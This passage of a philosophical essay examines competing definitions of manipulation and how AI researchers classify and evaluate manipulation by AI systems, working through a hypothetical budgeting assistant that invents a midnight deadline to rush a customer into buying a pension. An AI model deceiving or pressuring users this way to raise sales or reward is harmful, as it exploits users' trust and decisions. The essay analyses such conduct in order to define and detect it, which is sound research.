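To answer Buss's examples, a defender of the autonomy condition has to claim either that the charming date isn't manipulating anybody or that he is taking away a little control that the other person is happy to give up. Both answers are consistent with the condition, but the second means that undermining someone's autonomy can be harmless, which defenders rarely want to say.

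### The resolution to leave an abusive partner

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a harder case. Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The entry doesn't say how, so suppose he falsely tells her that her partner has already moved someone else in. Irving seems to be supporting her autonomy more than undermining it.

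His lie reduced Tonya's autonomy at the moment of choice, meaning her control over whether to go back that evening. But it probably protected her autonomy over her life as a whole, which an abusive partner could easily have destroyed. The entry's example of a teacher who manipulates a student into a class that later opens up new careers has the same structure.

If manipulation had to reduce autonomy over a whole life, neither Irving nor the teacher would count as manipulating anybody. That is hard to accept, since the cases are puzzling only because both of them plainly did. The version that survives says that manipulation reduces the target's control over the particular choice, whatever it does for her later. (How anyone would measure such a loss is another matter.)

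Staying away was Tonya's own considered aim, so Irving didn't steer her towards an end she hadn't chosen. If autonomy only required that people act on desires they endorse, she would have kept hers. The problem is that she stayed away because of an imaginary rival rather than because of what the man had done to her. The surviving version of the view must therefore be about how she reached her decision.

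Separating the two kinds of autonomy also helps us judge whether Irving acted wrongly. Most people would say that he was justified but that an honest way would have been better, perhaps reminding Tonya why she left. An autonomy theorist can say that Tonya's loss of autonomy at the moment of choice counts against the lie, but that her larger gain in autonomy later outweighs it. Some people will reject this trade because they think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy even to give her more of it later.

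The trade-off also gets worse with repetition. If Irving invents a new story every week for a year, Tonya may stay safe, but Irving will be running that part of her life. Susser and colleagues worry about online manipulation for much the same reason. They allow that a single manipulative act may be justified in an emergency, but they fear that such acts will become an ordinary part of life.

### Whether autonomy is part of welfare

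All of this assumes that autonomy and interests are different things. Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats autonomy as part of welfare. In its economic model, a person's welfare depends on the rights that protect her autonomy as well as on what she consumes. One of Perrier's reasons is that a person benefits less from satisfying a preference somebody induced in her than from satisfying one she formed herself. Another is that people value autonomy for its own sake.

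Even if Perrier is right, the autonomy condition implies the interest condition only if harm in one respect, rather than harm on balance, is enough to meet the interest condition. Ana's low-fee pension was worth +180 to her by her own weights. Let *a* be how bad it is for her, on the same scale, to lose control over the decision. The sale by deadline then leaves her with 180 − *a*. If *a* is 50, she is still 130 better off than with no pension, and if *a* is 200, she is 20 worse off. She is harmed in one respect whenever *a* is above zero, but harmed on balance only when *a* is above 180.

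The implication doesn't run the other way in any case. The open high-fee sale cost Ana 60 and took nothing from her autonomy.

Theories of welfare differ on whether *a* is above zero. For a hedonist, lost autonomy matters only if it leads to less pleasure or more pain, so a trick that Ana never discovers, and that does not reduce her enjoyment, does not make her worse off. On a desire theory, it depends on what the person wants. Scanlon wants to choose his own furniture, so a decorator who tricked him into a better sofa would frustrate that desire. Someone who would gladly leave the choice to the decorator has no such desire to frustrate.

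Some desire theorists count only desires that a person formed autonomously, which fits Perrier's first reason. But even on this view, not every loss of autonomy is a harm, because autonomy is used to determine which desires count. Tonya's desire to stay away from her partner was already her own when Irving's lie helped to satisfy it.

Objective-list theories imply that losing autonomy is always a harm only if the list includes autonomy, understood as control over each choice. If the list instead includes autonomy over a whole life, Irving's lie would count as a gain. If it includes knowledge but not autonomy, Ana's false belief about the deadline counts as a small loss, but the teenager's nagging does not count as a loss because it deceives nobody.

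Even someone who puts autonomy on the list may think that this misses part of its importance, because whether making a decision is good for a person is a separate question from whether the decision is hers to make. Sunstein keeps these questions apart in his two objections to manipulation. Tonya could agree that Irving's lie left her better off in every way, with more independence than she would otherwise have had, and still object that he had no right to make that decision for her.

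## The view that manipulation is a kind of process, whatever its results

Tonya can object to Irving's lie even though it helped her. She could have made much the same objection if she had seen through it, because he would still have tried to settle the matter for her with a made-up story. People who define manipulation by its process, whatever its results, take her objection to the failed lie seriously.

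Klenk's argument against the idea that manipulation must be hidden also supports this view, because it works against both harm conditions. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking her to imagine her colleagues' faces when they see the car. If manipulation must be hidden, he stops being manipulative once she notices what he is doing. Klenk objects that whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on how alert she was. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also implies that buyers who could have spotted the trick share the blame, and it encourages governments to educate buyers rather than restrain salesmen. A harm condition has the same defect, because the salesman would not count as manipulative if the buyer happened to escape harm.

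The argument is convincing about what it is to *act* manipulatively, but less informative about what it is to be manipulated, which Klenk says his definition doesn't cover. He offers a separate account in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), on which behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, whether or not anyone intended to manipulate. So a person could accept a process account of manipulative action and still hold that being manipulated requires some kind of harm to the victim.

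Most process accounts refer to what the influencer believes or cares about. To leave open whether software believes or cares about anything, suppose a salesman called Ben types the budgeting assistant's messages to Ana.

### Leading people astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* starts from eight cases that seem to have little in common. A swindler poses as a police officer and gets his victim to withdraw her savings. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn the stones into bread. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle argues that in all such cases the influencer is trying to lead someone astray, by pushing her beliefs, desires or emotions further from their ideals.

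Noggle defines these ideals by the influencer's own view of what would be ideal for the target. He avoids an objective standard because nobody has a procedure for settling which facts are relevant to a decision or how angry a person ought to be. One reason he gives for using the influencer's view is that lying works in a similar way, since a liar says what he believes is false, even if it happens to be true. Another is that a rule against manipulation is useless to people who can't tell when they are breaking it, and an influencer can usually tell what he thinks.

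On this account, to manipulate Ana, Ben must intend to move her away from what he thinks she should believe, want or feel, and nothing has to be true of Ana herself. He knows that the offer doesn't close at midnight, so all three deadlines are manipulative, including the one she saw through. Neither open sale is manipulative, because he tells her what he believes is true and relevant.

On this account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on the direction in which it pushes someone, not on the method. In Noggle's example, Jill is worried about lay-offs at work, and her partner Jack reminds her of them during an argument about whose family to visit for the holidays, so that she will be too anxious to resist him. This is manipulative, but vividly describing starving children to someone who cares too little about them is not, provided the speaker believes that they deserve the extra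 concern. Both speakers appeal to feelings, but only Jack tries to produce a feeling that he knows is irrelevant to the decision. By the same reasoning, graphic warnings about smoking need not be manipulative.

A drawback of this view is that sincerity becomes a complete excuse. If Ben's manager has told him that the offer really does close at midnight, Ben doesn't act manipulatively when he passes this on, even though Ana signs in the same hurry. That seems right. But Noggle also accepts that a racist who stirs up fears he shares is not manipulating anyone (he may be doing something worse), and this is harder to accept if the man would happily use any photograph that frightened people. Some manipulators also don't know their own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. The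 presents look like an attempt to make them feel guilty, yet Joan has no conscious intention of doing so.

Intentions are also hard for other people to check, so regulators can't do much with a rule that depends on them. To find out whether Smith manipulated Jones into a rage, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what he expects his words to do. Noggle concludes that the rule is mainly a matter of conscience and that blame or punishment would seldom work well.

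### Pressure as a kind of mistake

The 1996 account fits trickery better than it fits pressure. A mother who gives in to her son's nagging, for example, may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. In his 2025 book on manipulation, Noggle tries to explain both with what he calls the Mistake Account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the account holds that trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads her to choose *akratically*, or against her own better judgment through weakness of will. On this view, both are mistakes, and manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake.

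Unlike the earlier account, the Mistake Account, taken literally, requires the target to make a mistake, since an influence can't operate by inducing a mistake that nobody makes. Both sales by deadline count as manipulation because Ana acts on a falsehood. The failed deadline is only attempted manipulation. The open sales don't count, even the one that goes badly, because a bad result doesn't mean that Ana made a mistake. The Mistake Account would also count it as manipulation if Ben had invented nothing but had sent forty truthful reminders a day until Ana signed to make them stop, still thinking she ought to wait.

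Cohen doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will. To see why someone might, suppose Irving threatens to end his friendship with Tonya unless she drops her plan. She thinks it over, decides the friendship matters more, and drops the plan. She has followed her own judgment, which may well be correct. Most people would still call this emotional blackmail and count it as manipulative. Noggle could answer that the threat must have inflated the friendship's importance in her mind, or that Irving has changed her options and is really coercing her. Either might be true in a particular case, but nothing guarantees that one or the other is true in every case.

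### Tracking reasons and revealing them

In 2018, Moti Gorin defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A fuel gauge tracks the fuel in the tank because its needle would point elsewhere if there were less. In the same sense, an honest adviser tracks Ana's reasons, since he would have said something different if the pension had been wrong for her. Ben's deadline doesn't track them, because he sends the same message for the low-fee pension as for the high-fee one. Claudia Mills made a similar point in 1995, writing that for a manipulator "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one".

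Gorin's definition requires the influencer to use such a process deliberately. It doesn't require the target to reason badly, and he says explicitly that she may remain rational. Ana might reason impeccably from the false deadline that, since the offer ends tonight and looks decent, she had better take it. All three deadlines fail to track her reasons, while the open sales do track them, as far as anyone could have at the time.

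Klenk asks for less than a deliberate failure. On his definition, an influencer acts manipulatively if and only if he

- aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- disregards whether that method reveals to her whatever reasons she may have for it.

Klenk's test is whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the person he is influencing. It is not enough for him to care whether that person has reasons. Parents who trick a small child into going to bed care about the child's sleep, but they don't care whether the trick shows the child why sleep is a good idea, so they count as manipulative. Klenk doesn't think such parents are usually doing anything wrong. He uses "manipulative" as a description and treats whether the act is wrong as a separate question.

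His definition has two advantages over its rivals. It can count the racist who will use any photograph that works as a manipulator, even if his fears are sincere, because he doesn't care whether the photograph shows people anything true. It also excludes some influences that bypass reflection. Shouting "duck!" at someone engages very little of her capacity for deliberation, which is Sunstein's criterion, but it does alert her to an excellent reason for ducking.

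On Klenk's definition, all three deadlines in Ana's case count as manipulation, but the verdict on the open sales depends on Ben's motives. If he set out the fees and the fund's record so that she could see what she had reason to do, he didn't manipulate her. But suppose he did it because his sales figures showed that accurate information sold more pensions than countdown clocks, and he would have switched to clocks if the figures had gone the other way. Then he didn't care whether his method revealed her reasons, and the definition makes him manipulative although every word was accurate. Klenk accepts that a great many ordinary sales will count as manipulative, and replies that this is no problem as long as the word isn't an accusation. His position is consistent, but it puts the con man and the self-interested honest shopkeeper in the same category, so anyone who wants to stop con men will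 need a further test to tell the two apart.

### Turning a person's agency against itself

In Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manipulator intentionally interferes with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she falls short. Manipulation differs from other interference because the manipulator exploits her own ability to deliberate. Renzo points out in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021) that drugging her would also stop her from responding to reasons, but it wouldn't be manipulation, because she would no longer be deciding anything. Tom Sawyer's friends do deliberate and decide for themselves to paint the fence, but Tom brings about that decision by pretending to enjoy painting.

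You can fall short in two ways. You can fail to do what you have reason to do, as when a colleague plays on your insecurity to get you to oppose an anti-discrimination policy at work. Or you can do what you have reason to do for the wrong reason, as when he gets you to support the policy only because it will impress your boss.

This second clause lets Renzo's account handle the low-fee sale by deadline, in which Ana had good reason to buy the pension but bought it because of the deadline. The high-fee sale by deadline falls under the first clause. The failed deadline didn't interfere with anything, so this account, like the Mistake Account, would most naturally treat it as an attempt.

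| Account | What must be true of the influencer | What must be true of the target | Two sales by deadline | Failed deadline | Open sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noggle, 1996 | He intends to push her away from what he thinks is ideal for her | Nothing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noggle, 2025 | His influence works by inducing a mistake | She makes the mistake | Yes | Attempt only | No |
| Gorin | He deliberately uses a process that doesn't track reasons | Nothing; her reasoning may be sound | Yes | Yes | No |
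| Klenk | He doesn't care whether his method reveals her reasons | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Depends on his motives |
| Renzo, 2025 | He intends her to respond badly to her reasons | She deliberates, and falls short | Yes | Attempt only | No |

### Cases with no harm and no lost autonomy

All five accounts count the low-fee sale by deadline as manipulation, so none of them requires financial harm to Ana. It is harder to find a clearly manipulative influence that harms neither interests nor autonomy.

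Noggle lists Satan's failed temptation of Christ as manipulative, even though it leaves Christ no worse off and entirely in command of himself. Someone who thinks that "manipulate" is a success verb will reply that Satan only tried to manipulate him. A case in which the influence works would therefore be better.

Renzo gives three cases. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and fakes overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, so that Bianca will kill Clint. In the second, an odd effect of the light misleads her instead. In the third, Al honestly and reasonably believes that Clint has a bomb, and persuades her. Following Sarah Buss, Renzo concedes that Bianca exercises her autonomous agency just as much in the first case as in the other two. Yet Al manipulates her only in the first. So manipulation doesn't seem to depend on how much autonomy the target has left.

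The conclusion that follows is slightly weaker. A defender of the autonomy condition can say that Bianca had less control over her choice in all three cases, because each time it rested on a falsehood, and that manipulation requires both this loss of control and someone who meant to cause it. If so, the bomb cases show that reduced control isn't sufficient for manipulation, but leave open whether it is necessary.

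A wartime case that Klenk takes from Krstić and Saville involves no such falsehood. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who desert. Those soldiers know the promise is false, and the Japanese know that they know. But white soldiers can't be sure of this, and each suspects that some of his comrades are racists who will expect desertions. Trust breaks down, and the army withdraws the African American units. The commanders are responding to real distrust, and may be choosing sensibly under the circumstances. But the army loses strength, so the case doesn't show that manipulation can be harmless. Because the propaganda changes the commanders' situation more than their minds, the case also resembles what Rudinow's malingerer does to the psychiatrist.

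Renzo's office example comes closest to avoiding both kinds of harm. If the boss really will be impressed, and you support a good policy for that reason, you lose nothing and know exactly why you acted. But then your colleague may only have mentioned an incentive. Cohen's story of Daphne leading Gabby to option D had the same weakness. When an influence works, leaves the target no worse off and takes away none of their control, people are much less sure that it was manipulation. The process view therefore gets its best support from attempts that fail, and from Klenk's argument that a target's luck or alertness shouldn't determine what the influencer did.

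### Which reasons count

A definition of manipulation in terms of reasons is incomplete until it specifies which reasons count. These could be the reasons the target believes they have or the reasons they actually have, and they could be reasons of self-interest or of morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the main unanswered question for accounts such as Gorin's and Renzo's.

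The low-fee sale by deadline shows why it matters which reasons count. Ana believes the offer ends at midnight, sees that as a good reason to hurry, and hurries. If only reasons as she sees them count, she has responded to hers correctly, and Ben hasn't interfered with anything. So these accounts need reasons that hold whether or not she knows about them. But when the interrogator flatters a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, the terrorist has every moral reason to reveal it, while his self-interest and his own values may give him none. Whether the interrogator has led him away from his reasons depends on which of these standards we use, and Gorin's phrase by itself doesn't specify one. Renzo can say that the terrorist fell short either way, since even if he did the right thing, he did it out of vanity.

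Noggle's 1996 account avoids the problem because it depends only on what the influencer thinks, but this makes it lenient towards people who are sure of themselves. Suppose Ben knows of an accurate article criticising the low-fee fund. He thinks it has no real bearing on Ana's choice and would only put her off, so he doesn't mention it. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation": the persuader believes that his conclusion is true and justified, and withholds correct information for fear that it will mislead. By Noggle's definition Ben isn't manipulating Ana, because he is steering her towards what he takes to be ideal, though Ana may reasonably feel that she should have been able to judge the article for herself.

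Another difficulty is that people are far from ideal to begin with, which Dowding and Oprea complained in 2024 that many philosophical accounts overlook. Suppose Ana has thought for years that she ought to start a pension but keeps putting it off. The invented deadline gives her a false belief, which moves her away from one of Noggle's ideals, but it also gets her to do what she thinks she should, which moves her towards another. Noggle could say that one push in the wrong direction is enough for manipulation. The definition would then remain usable, but someone could act manipulatively while making another person more rational on the whole.

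### Whether harm comes back under another name

Critics suspect that words like "ideal" and "mistake" still depend on interests or autonomy. This is mostly untrue of interests, since a mistake can leave someone better off, as it did the president who believed a lie about Princeton.

The suspicion about autonomy is better founded. Some philosophers define autonomy as the capacity to respond to reasons, so an account of manipulation as interference with that response will be close to the autonomy condition. Noggle himself says that his ideals are tied to the goals of rational and moral agency, and that trying to thwart those goals degrades a person.

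Still, an account can mention a harm without requiring that it happen. The definition of attempted arson must mention fire, but a man can be guilty of it even if his match went out. Noggle's 1996 account mentions autonomy in the same way, as something the influencer is trying to damage. In the Mistake Account and Renzo's account, the target does fall short, and that is hard to distinguish from losing some control over the particular choice. The most defensible version of the autonomy condition requires such a loss. Gorin's and Klenk's accounts are further from an autonomy condition, since neither requires anything to go wrong in the target. Klenk's is the furthest, because the influencer needn't even be trying to make the target reason badly, but it is also the one that can count an honest shopkeeper as a manipulator.

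### Gibert's claim that the wrong lies elsewhere

Process theorists usually hold that a bad process not only makes an influence manipulative but also makes it wrong. Sophie Gibert disputes the second claim in her 2023 article *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, whose abstract appears in Soziopolis' *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023). She argues that manipulation is wrong not because of what it does to the target's practical reasoning, but only when, and because, it infringes some other right that the target has against interference.

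Gibert's argument relies on cases, several of which Parmer (2024) describes in a reply to her, *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap afterwards. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, hoping that he will try something reckless. A negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by exploiting his fragile masculinity. Each of them makes somebody's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything even slightly wrong.

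Parmer answers that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, although locking people up is wrong without some special justification. He adds that manipulation in sport and business is more controversial than Gibert allows, and that where it is acceptable, the conventions of the competition may explain why. His strongest objection concerns a case in which Molly and her friend Sue are competing for Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Tom is not tall, and Molly hopes he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert assumes this right exists while denying that there is a right against manipulation, and has no general theory to explain why one exists and the other doesn't.

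Gibert can probably rely on the right not to be misled, since it is familiar, and it explains what Ben does wrong in the low-fee sale by deadline. Pressure is harder for her to explain. A teenager who asks for a phone forty times misleads nobody, and it is not clear that his parents have a right not to be asked again. If his nagging is wrong, Gibert has to identify a right that it infringes, and she avoids Parmer's complaint only if we would have recognised that right anyway.

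Renzo, who criticises Gibert's view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), thinks the wrong lies in manipulation itself. In another paper from the same year, he says that a manipulator takes over someone's ability to act on reasons and uses it for his own ends, which is "a special form of using someone as a means". On that view, Ana can complain not only that Ben lied to her but also that he used her prudence to get her signature. But the saleswoman also uses her customer's reasoning to sell ties. Renzo must either say that she wrongs the customer a little or explain why his account doesn't cover her trick. Gibert's case is strongest for people who see nothing wrong with putting the suits first.

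## Whether the definition for AI systems should condemn or only describe

Defining "manipulation" as wrongful influence would quickly end the argument about the saleswoman who shows the suits first. If she does nothing wrong, she isn't manipulating anybody. Philosophers call this a fully moralized definition because the moral verdict is part of the meaning, just as some people define murder as wrongful homicide.

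A fully moralized definition gives little help to anyone who has to apply it. An engineer who must search 10,000 of the budgeting assistant's conversations for "wrongful influence" has to work out for herself what is wrongful. The definition also implies, oddly, that the interrogator who flatters the terrorist doesn't manipulate him if the flattery is right.

Partly moralized definitions are more popular. They identify manipulation by a feature we already have reason to dislike, such as deception or the bypassing of reason, without mentioning wrongness. Purely descriptive definitions don't imply that manipulation is suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the evolutionary psychologist David Buss, who uses "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for "influence". Jongepier and Klenk ask whether manipulation is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates,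 as "cruel" does, but leave the question open.

The line between partly moralized and descriptive definitions isn't sharp, since a suspect feature can be a plain matter of fact. Anyone can check whether the offer to Ana really closed at midnight, but it is harder to check whether her guilt was excessive or her reasoning "degraded" without judging how she ought to have felt or thought.

### Wood's case for describing first

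In a 2014 chapter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Wood argued against moralized definitions of "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation". He thinks a moral argument should point to facts that give us reasons to condemn or approve of something, and that these words are most useful when they refer to such facts. Suppose Ana complains that the assistant manipulated her, and the company asks what was wrong with that. She has given no reason if "manipulation" just means wrongful influence, but if it means influence by deception, she has made a claim that the company can check and must either deny or defend.

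Wood had already treated "exploitation" in the same way. In *Exploitation* (1995), he says that exploiting a person means making use of her by taking advantage of a vulnerability, and that this isn't wrong by definition. We usually object to it because we also believe it is shameful to do and degrading to suffer. Someone who rejects that belief can still agree with people who hold it about which employers exploit their workers.

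Wood's argument works against definitions that include the verdict that manipulation is wrong, but not against partly moralized ones, which also give Ana a fact to point to. Even Gibert, who traces the wrong of manipulation to other rights, could accept Wood's argument. She could use a descriptive word to collect the cases and then ask which right, if any, each infringes.

### Cohen's claim that manipulation isn't typically bad

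On Wood's position, a descriptive word might still refer to something that is nearly always bad. Cohen (2025) denies this in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, so no set of conditions fits all and only the cases of manipulation. An influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest examples.

Cohen connects the examples through the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better when an influence gets inside the target's head, exploits her psychological weak points, isn't transparent, has effects on her that she doesn't want, or departs from what people expect in the situation. None of these features is required, so unwanted effects, which are close to harm, can make an influence more manipulative but aren't necessary for manipulation.

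Cohen also thinks manipulation is "not even typically bad". He has in mind the small manoeuvres that calm an insecure guest or get two people past a misunderstanding when reasoning with them would only make things worse. Manipulation seems bad to us, he says, because the most extreme examples are bad. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he adds that manipulation can't be pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

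This last argument is weaker than it looks, because if manipulation is a cluster concept, we shouldn't expect any interesting feature to be present in every case. The lack of a shared wrong-making feature is therefore weak evidence that some cases aren't wrong. Each could be wrong for a different reason, just as every disease is bad for the patient although no symptom is common to all diseases. So Cohen's argument depends on the harmless social cases, and people disagree about whether those are manipulation at all. Someone who thinks the host was merely being tactful will say that Cohen has made manipulation look innocent by applying the word too broadly.

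The usual objection to neutral definitions is that they leave out part of what people mean by "manipulation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we typically call an influence manipulation partly to express disapproval. A neutral term may suit scientists who study how organisms affect each other's behaviour, but it is less suitable for identifying the influences we object to. Even with a neutral definition, we would still have to ask why the wrongful cases are wrong.

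Suppose an AI company announces that its model manipulated users in 8% of conversations. Readers will take this as an admission of wrongdoing, even if a footnote explains that half of those conversations were pep talks. Wood could accept this and still keep his view, since he would only need to choose a less loaded word for the public announcement.

### How AI researchers have defined it

An early definition for AI comes from Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, written at DeepMind when GPT-3 was the leading example of a large language model. A language agent, in their sense, is a system that acts only by producing text. Its communication is manipulative if a person responds to it in a way that benefits the agent, and the response results from at least one of these causes:

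- the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
- the person adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced emotion;
- the person was under pressure, because the agent would impose a cost for not doing what it said.

Kenton and colleagues' definition requires neither harm to the person nor intention by the agent. They discuss Barnhill's clause about self-interest but leave it out because, for safety purposes, they would rather know about all of these behaviours, including any that help people. They take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. They also admit that the definition may be too broad, since a story with a plot twist, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener, could satisfy it.

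The condition that the agent must benefit has a stranger effect, because it makes the classification depend on how the system was trained. "Benefit" here means something like a higher reward under the system's training objective. If the budgeting assistant's training rewards it for sales, both cases in which a deadline leads Ana to buy count as manipulation. But suppose its training rewards only accurate arithmetic, and it picked up the false deadline from old advertisements in its data. Ana's purchase then doesn't increase its reward, so the definition treats the deadline as an error rather than manipulation. The distinction makes no difference to Ana, but it is useful to developers, who can remove a reward for misleading people more easily than they can remove every mistake.

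Two years later, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organised the possible definitions around four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has *intent* if it behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve some objective, whether or not it has a mind. Its influence is *covert* to the extent that people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them.

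Carroll and colleagues explain why harm is hard to include in the definition. To say that a news recommender harmed its users, we have to compare them with how they would have been without it. "Without it" could mean random posts, the newest posts first, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If users would have drifted to the left or the right by themselves, somebody also has to decide whether that drift is an acceptable baseline. Collecting more data won't settle that question, and Carroll and colleagues expect it to be politically fraught.

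The preprint submitted for review proposed that a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change a person intentionally and covertly. Under this definition, harm is neither necessary nor sufficient. The preprint acknowledged a difficulty with "as if". For any behaviour, we can write an objective that awards 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else, so every system that influences people acts as if it had an incentive to. The preprint suggested counting only objectives that are simpler than the behaviour they explain. A system that covertly influences many people in many settings would then count as manipulative, while one that did so once and otherwise behaved at random probably would not.

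The final version, from October 2023, keeps the four features but offers no definition of its own, so citations of "Carroll's definition" refer to a draft. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a policy paper from August 2023, had already used the features to interpret the phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques", although it expressed doubt that manipulation has to be covert.

Some earlier researchers avoided judgments about harm by defining manipulation much more broadly. Carroll and colleagues report that Evans and Kasirzadeh classed all intentional influence on users as manipulative, and that Zhu and colleagues counted any significant change in a person's preferences. But people's preferences change all the time, often for the better, and a system that avoided all intentional influence would be much less useful.

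In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues returned to a partly moralized definition, on which exploiting a bias counts only if it is also likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They need the second condition because, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out, much sensible thinking bypasses conscious deliberation. People believe what others tell them without reasoning it through, and they often choose the option they recognise, which is reasonable when better options tend to be better known. A definition based only on bypassed deliberation would wrongly classify an assistant that used these habits honestly as manipulative.

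El-Sayed and colleagues mostly write of "manipulation" and "harmful persuasion". In later work from Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues use "harmful manipulation" and "manipulation" interchangeably, because they think all manipulation involves process harm. They would therefore look for the invented deadline in the low-fee sale, even though Ana gained from the sale. A reader who takes "harmful manipulation" to be only one kind of manipulation could easily assume they would ignore this sale.

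Researchers have not settled on one approach since. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, with no condition about harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It adds that researchers still disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

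The Safety Report also shows how easily the neutral and condemning senses of "manipulation" get mixed up. It says many ethicists regard manipulative content as intrinsically harmful because the people it works on are not in control of their own behaviour. Yet its list of experiments on "manipulation capabilities" includes one in which 2,190 people talked to an AI system about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by 16.5 percentage points, which the report describes as arguably beneficial persuasion.

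### A maths tutor and some lucky customers

Any definition will misclassify some cases, so we should ask which ones. Carroll and colleagues mention systems that choose the order of maths exercises to help students learn. Suppose such a tutor picks exercises that will convince a nervous pupil, correctly, that she can do algebra. The tutor is designed to change her beliefs and would be useless if it didn't.

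A definition that covers all intentional influence would flag this tutor. The 2023 draft definition might too, because few pupils know why a particular exercise comes next, though the school could fix that by explaining how the tutor works. The definitions from Kenton and colleagues and from El-Sayed and colleagues would not need to flag it, as long as the pupil is forming a true belief from good evidence. They would start to apply if the tutor told her that an easy exercise was a hard one.

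A definition that requires harm has the opposite problem. Suppose the budgeting assistant invents a deadline for every customer but sells only the low-fee pension, so that 1,000 customers like Ana each gain 180. Nobody is worse off, so under this definition the assistant isn't manipulating anyone. The next month, the company starts earning a larger commission on the high-fee pension and has the assistant sell that instead. The customers now lose 60 each, although the assistant is using the same trick. Testing for false deadlines would have caught the problem while it was still harmless.

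How much each mistake matters depends on the setting. Let *p* be the probability that a suspicious pattern of influence is one we would want to stop, *M* the cost of missing it if it is, and *F* the cost of flagging it if it isn't. Ignoring the pattern has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, so flagging is better when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, we should flag only patterns that are more likely than not to be a problem. If a missed case is nine times as bad, we should flag any pattern with more than a 10% chance of being a problem. This supports the view of Carroll and colleagues that a very broad definition is easier to justify where the stakes are high. The same definition would be a poor choice for schools, where a false alarm could deprive pupils of a good tutor and a missed case might do little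 damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that measures against manipulation will curtail some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI.

### A descriptive label with a separate harm score

An evaluator can avoid choosing by first labeling the influence according to what the system did, then scoring the harm separately. The influence on both of Ana's deadline purchases would get the same label, but the evaluator would record a gain of 180 for one and a loss of 60 for the other. Akbulut and colleagues do something similar in their 2026 experiments, where they count manipulative cues separately from changes in what people believe and do.

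The advantage is that a mistake in one record doesn't affect the other. The arguments about baselines that trouble Carroll and colleagues still arise for the harm score, but the evaluator can report that the deadline was false without settling them. El-Sayed and colleagues make a related point about calorie tracking, which can bring one user to a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. People will disagree more about such outcomes than about whether it is acceptable to subvert someone's reasoning.

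A single label is still cruder than it needs to be. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who gives a client sound scientific reasons to exercise and also shames him about his body. "Shamed the client about his body" describes that conversation better than "manipulative" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill similarly suggested in 2022 that in much of applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than isolating the feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. An evaluator could follow her advice by logging invented deadlines, threats and flattery as separate items. This also fits Cohen's view that manipulation comes in degrees.

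However, keeping two records doesn't settle how to act on them. If a company acts only when the harm score is high, it has brought back the requirement of harm, and the lucky customers' assistant passes again. If it acts on every label, it is treating the label as a condemnation. So whoever uses the records has to say in advance whether a deceptive method is enough by itself to justify action.

Whether the definition should condemn or only describe should depend on how a positive result will be used. A developer testing a model before release can't yet measure its effects on real customers, and a false alarm may waste only an afternoon, so a broad list of behaviours makes sense. A developer who trains a model to avoid everything on that list needs to be more careful, because the model may also stop encouraging nervous pupils. A regulator who wants to fine a company has to justify the penalty,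 and may reasonably also require evidence of harm or of a plainly unacceptable method, such as inventing a deadline.

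## Whether influence for a person's own good can be manipulation

A regulator who fined the company for inventing a deadline would have to justify the fine to Ana, who gained 180 by her own weights when the deadline rushed her into the low-fee pension. She might well be glad that the company lied. This sale divides the three views more sharply than any other case, because only those who require harm to interests must deny that it was manipulation.

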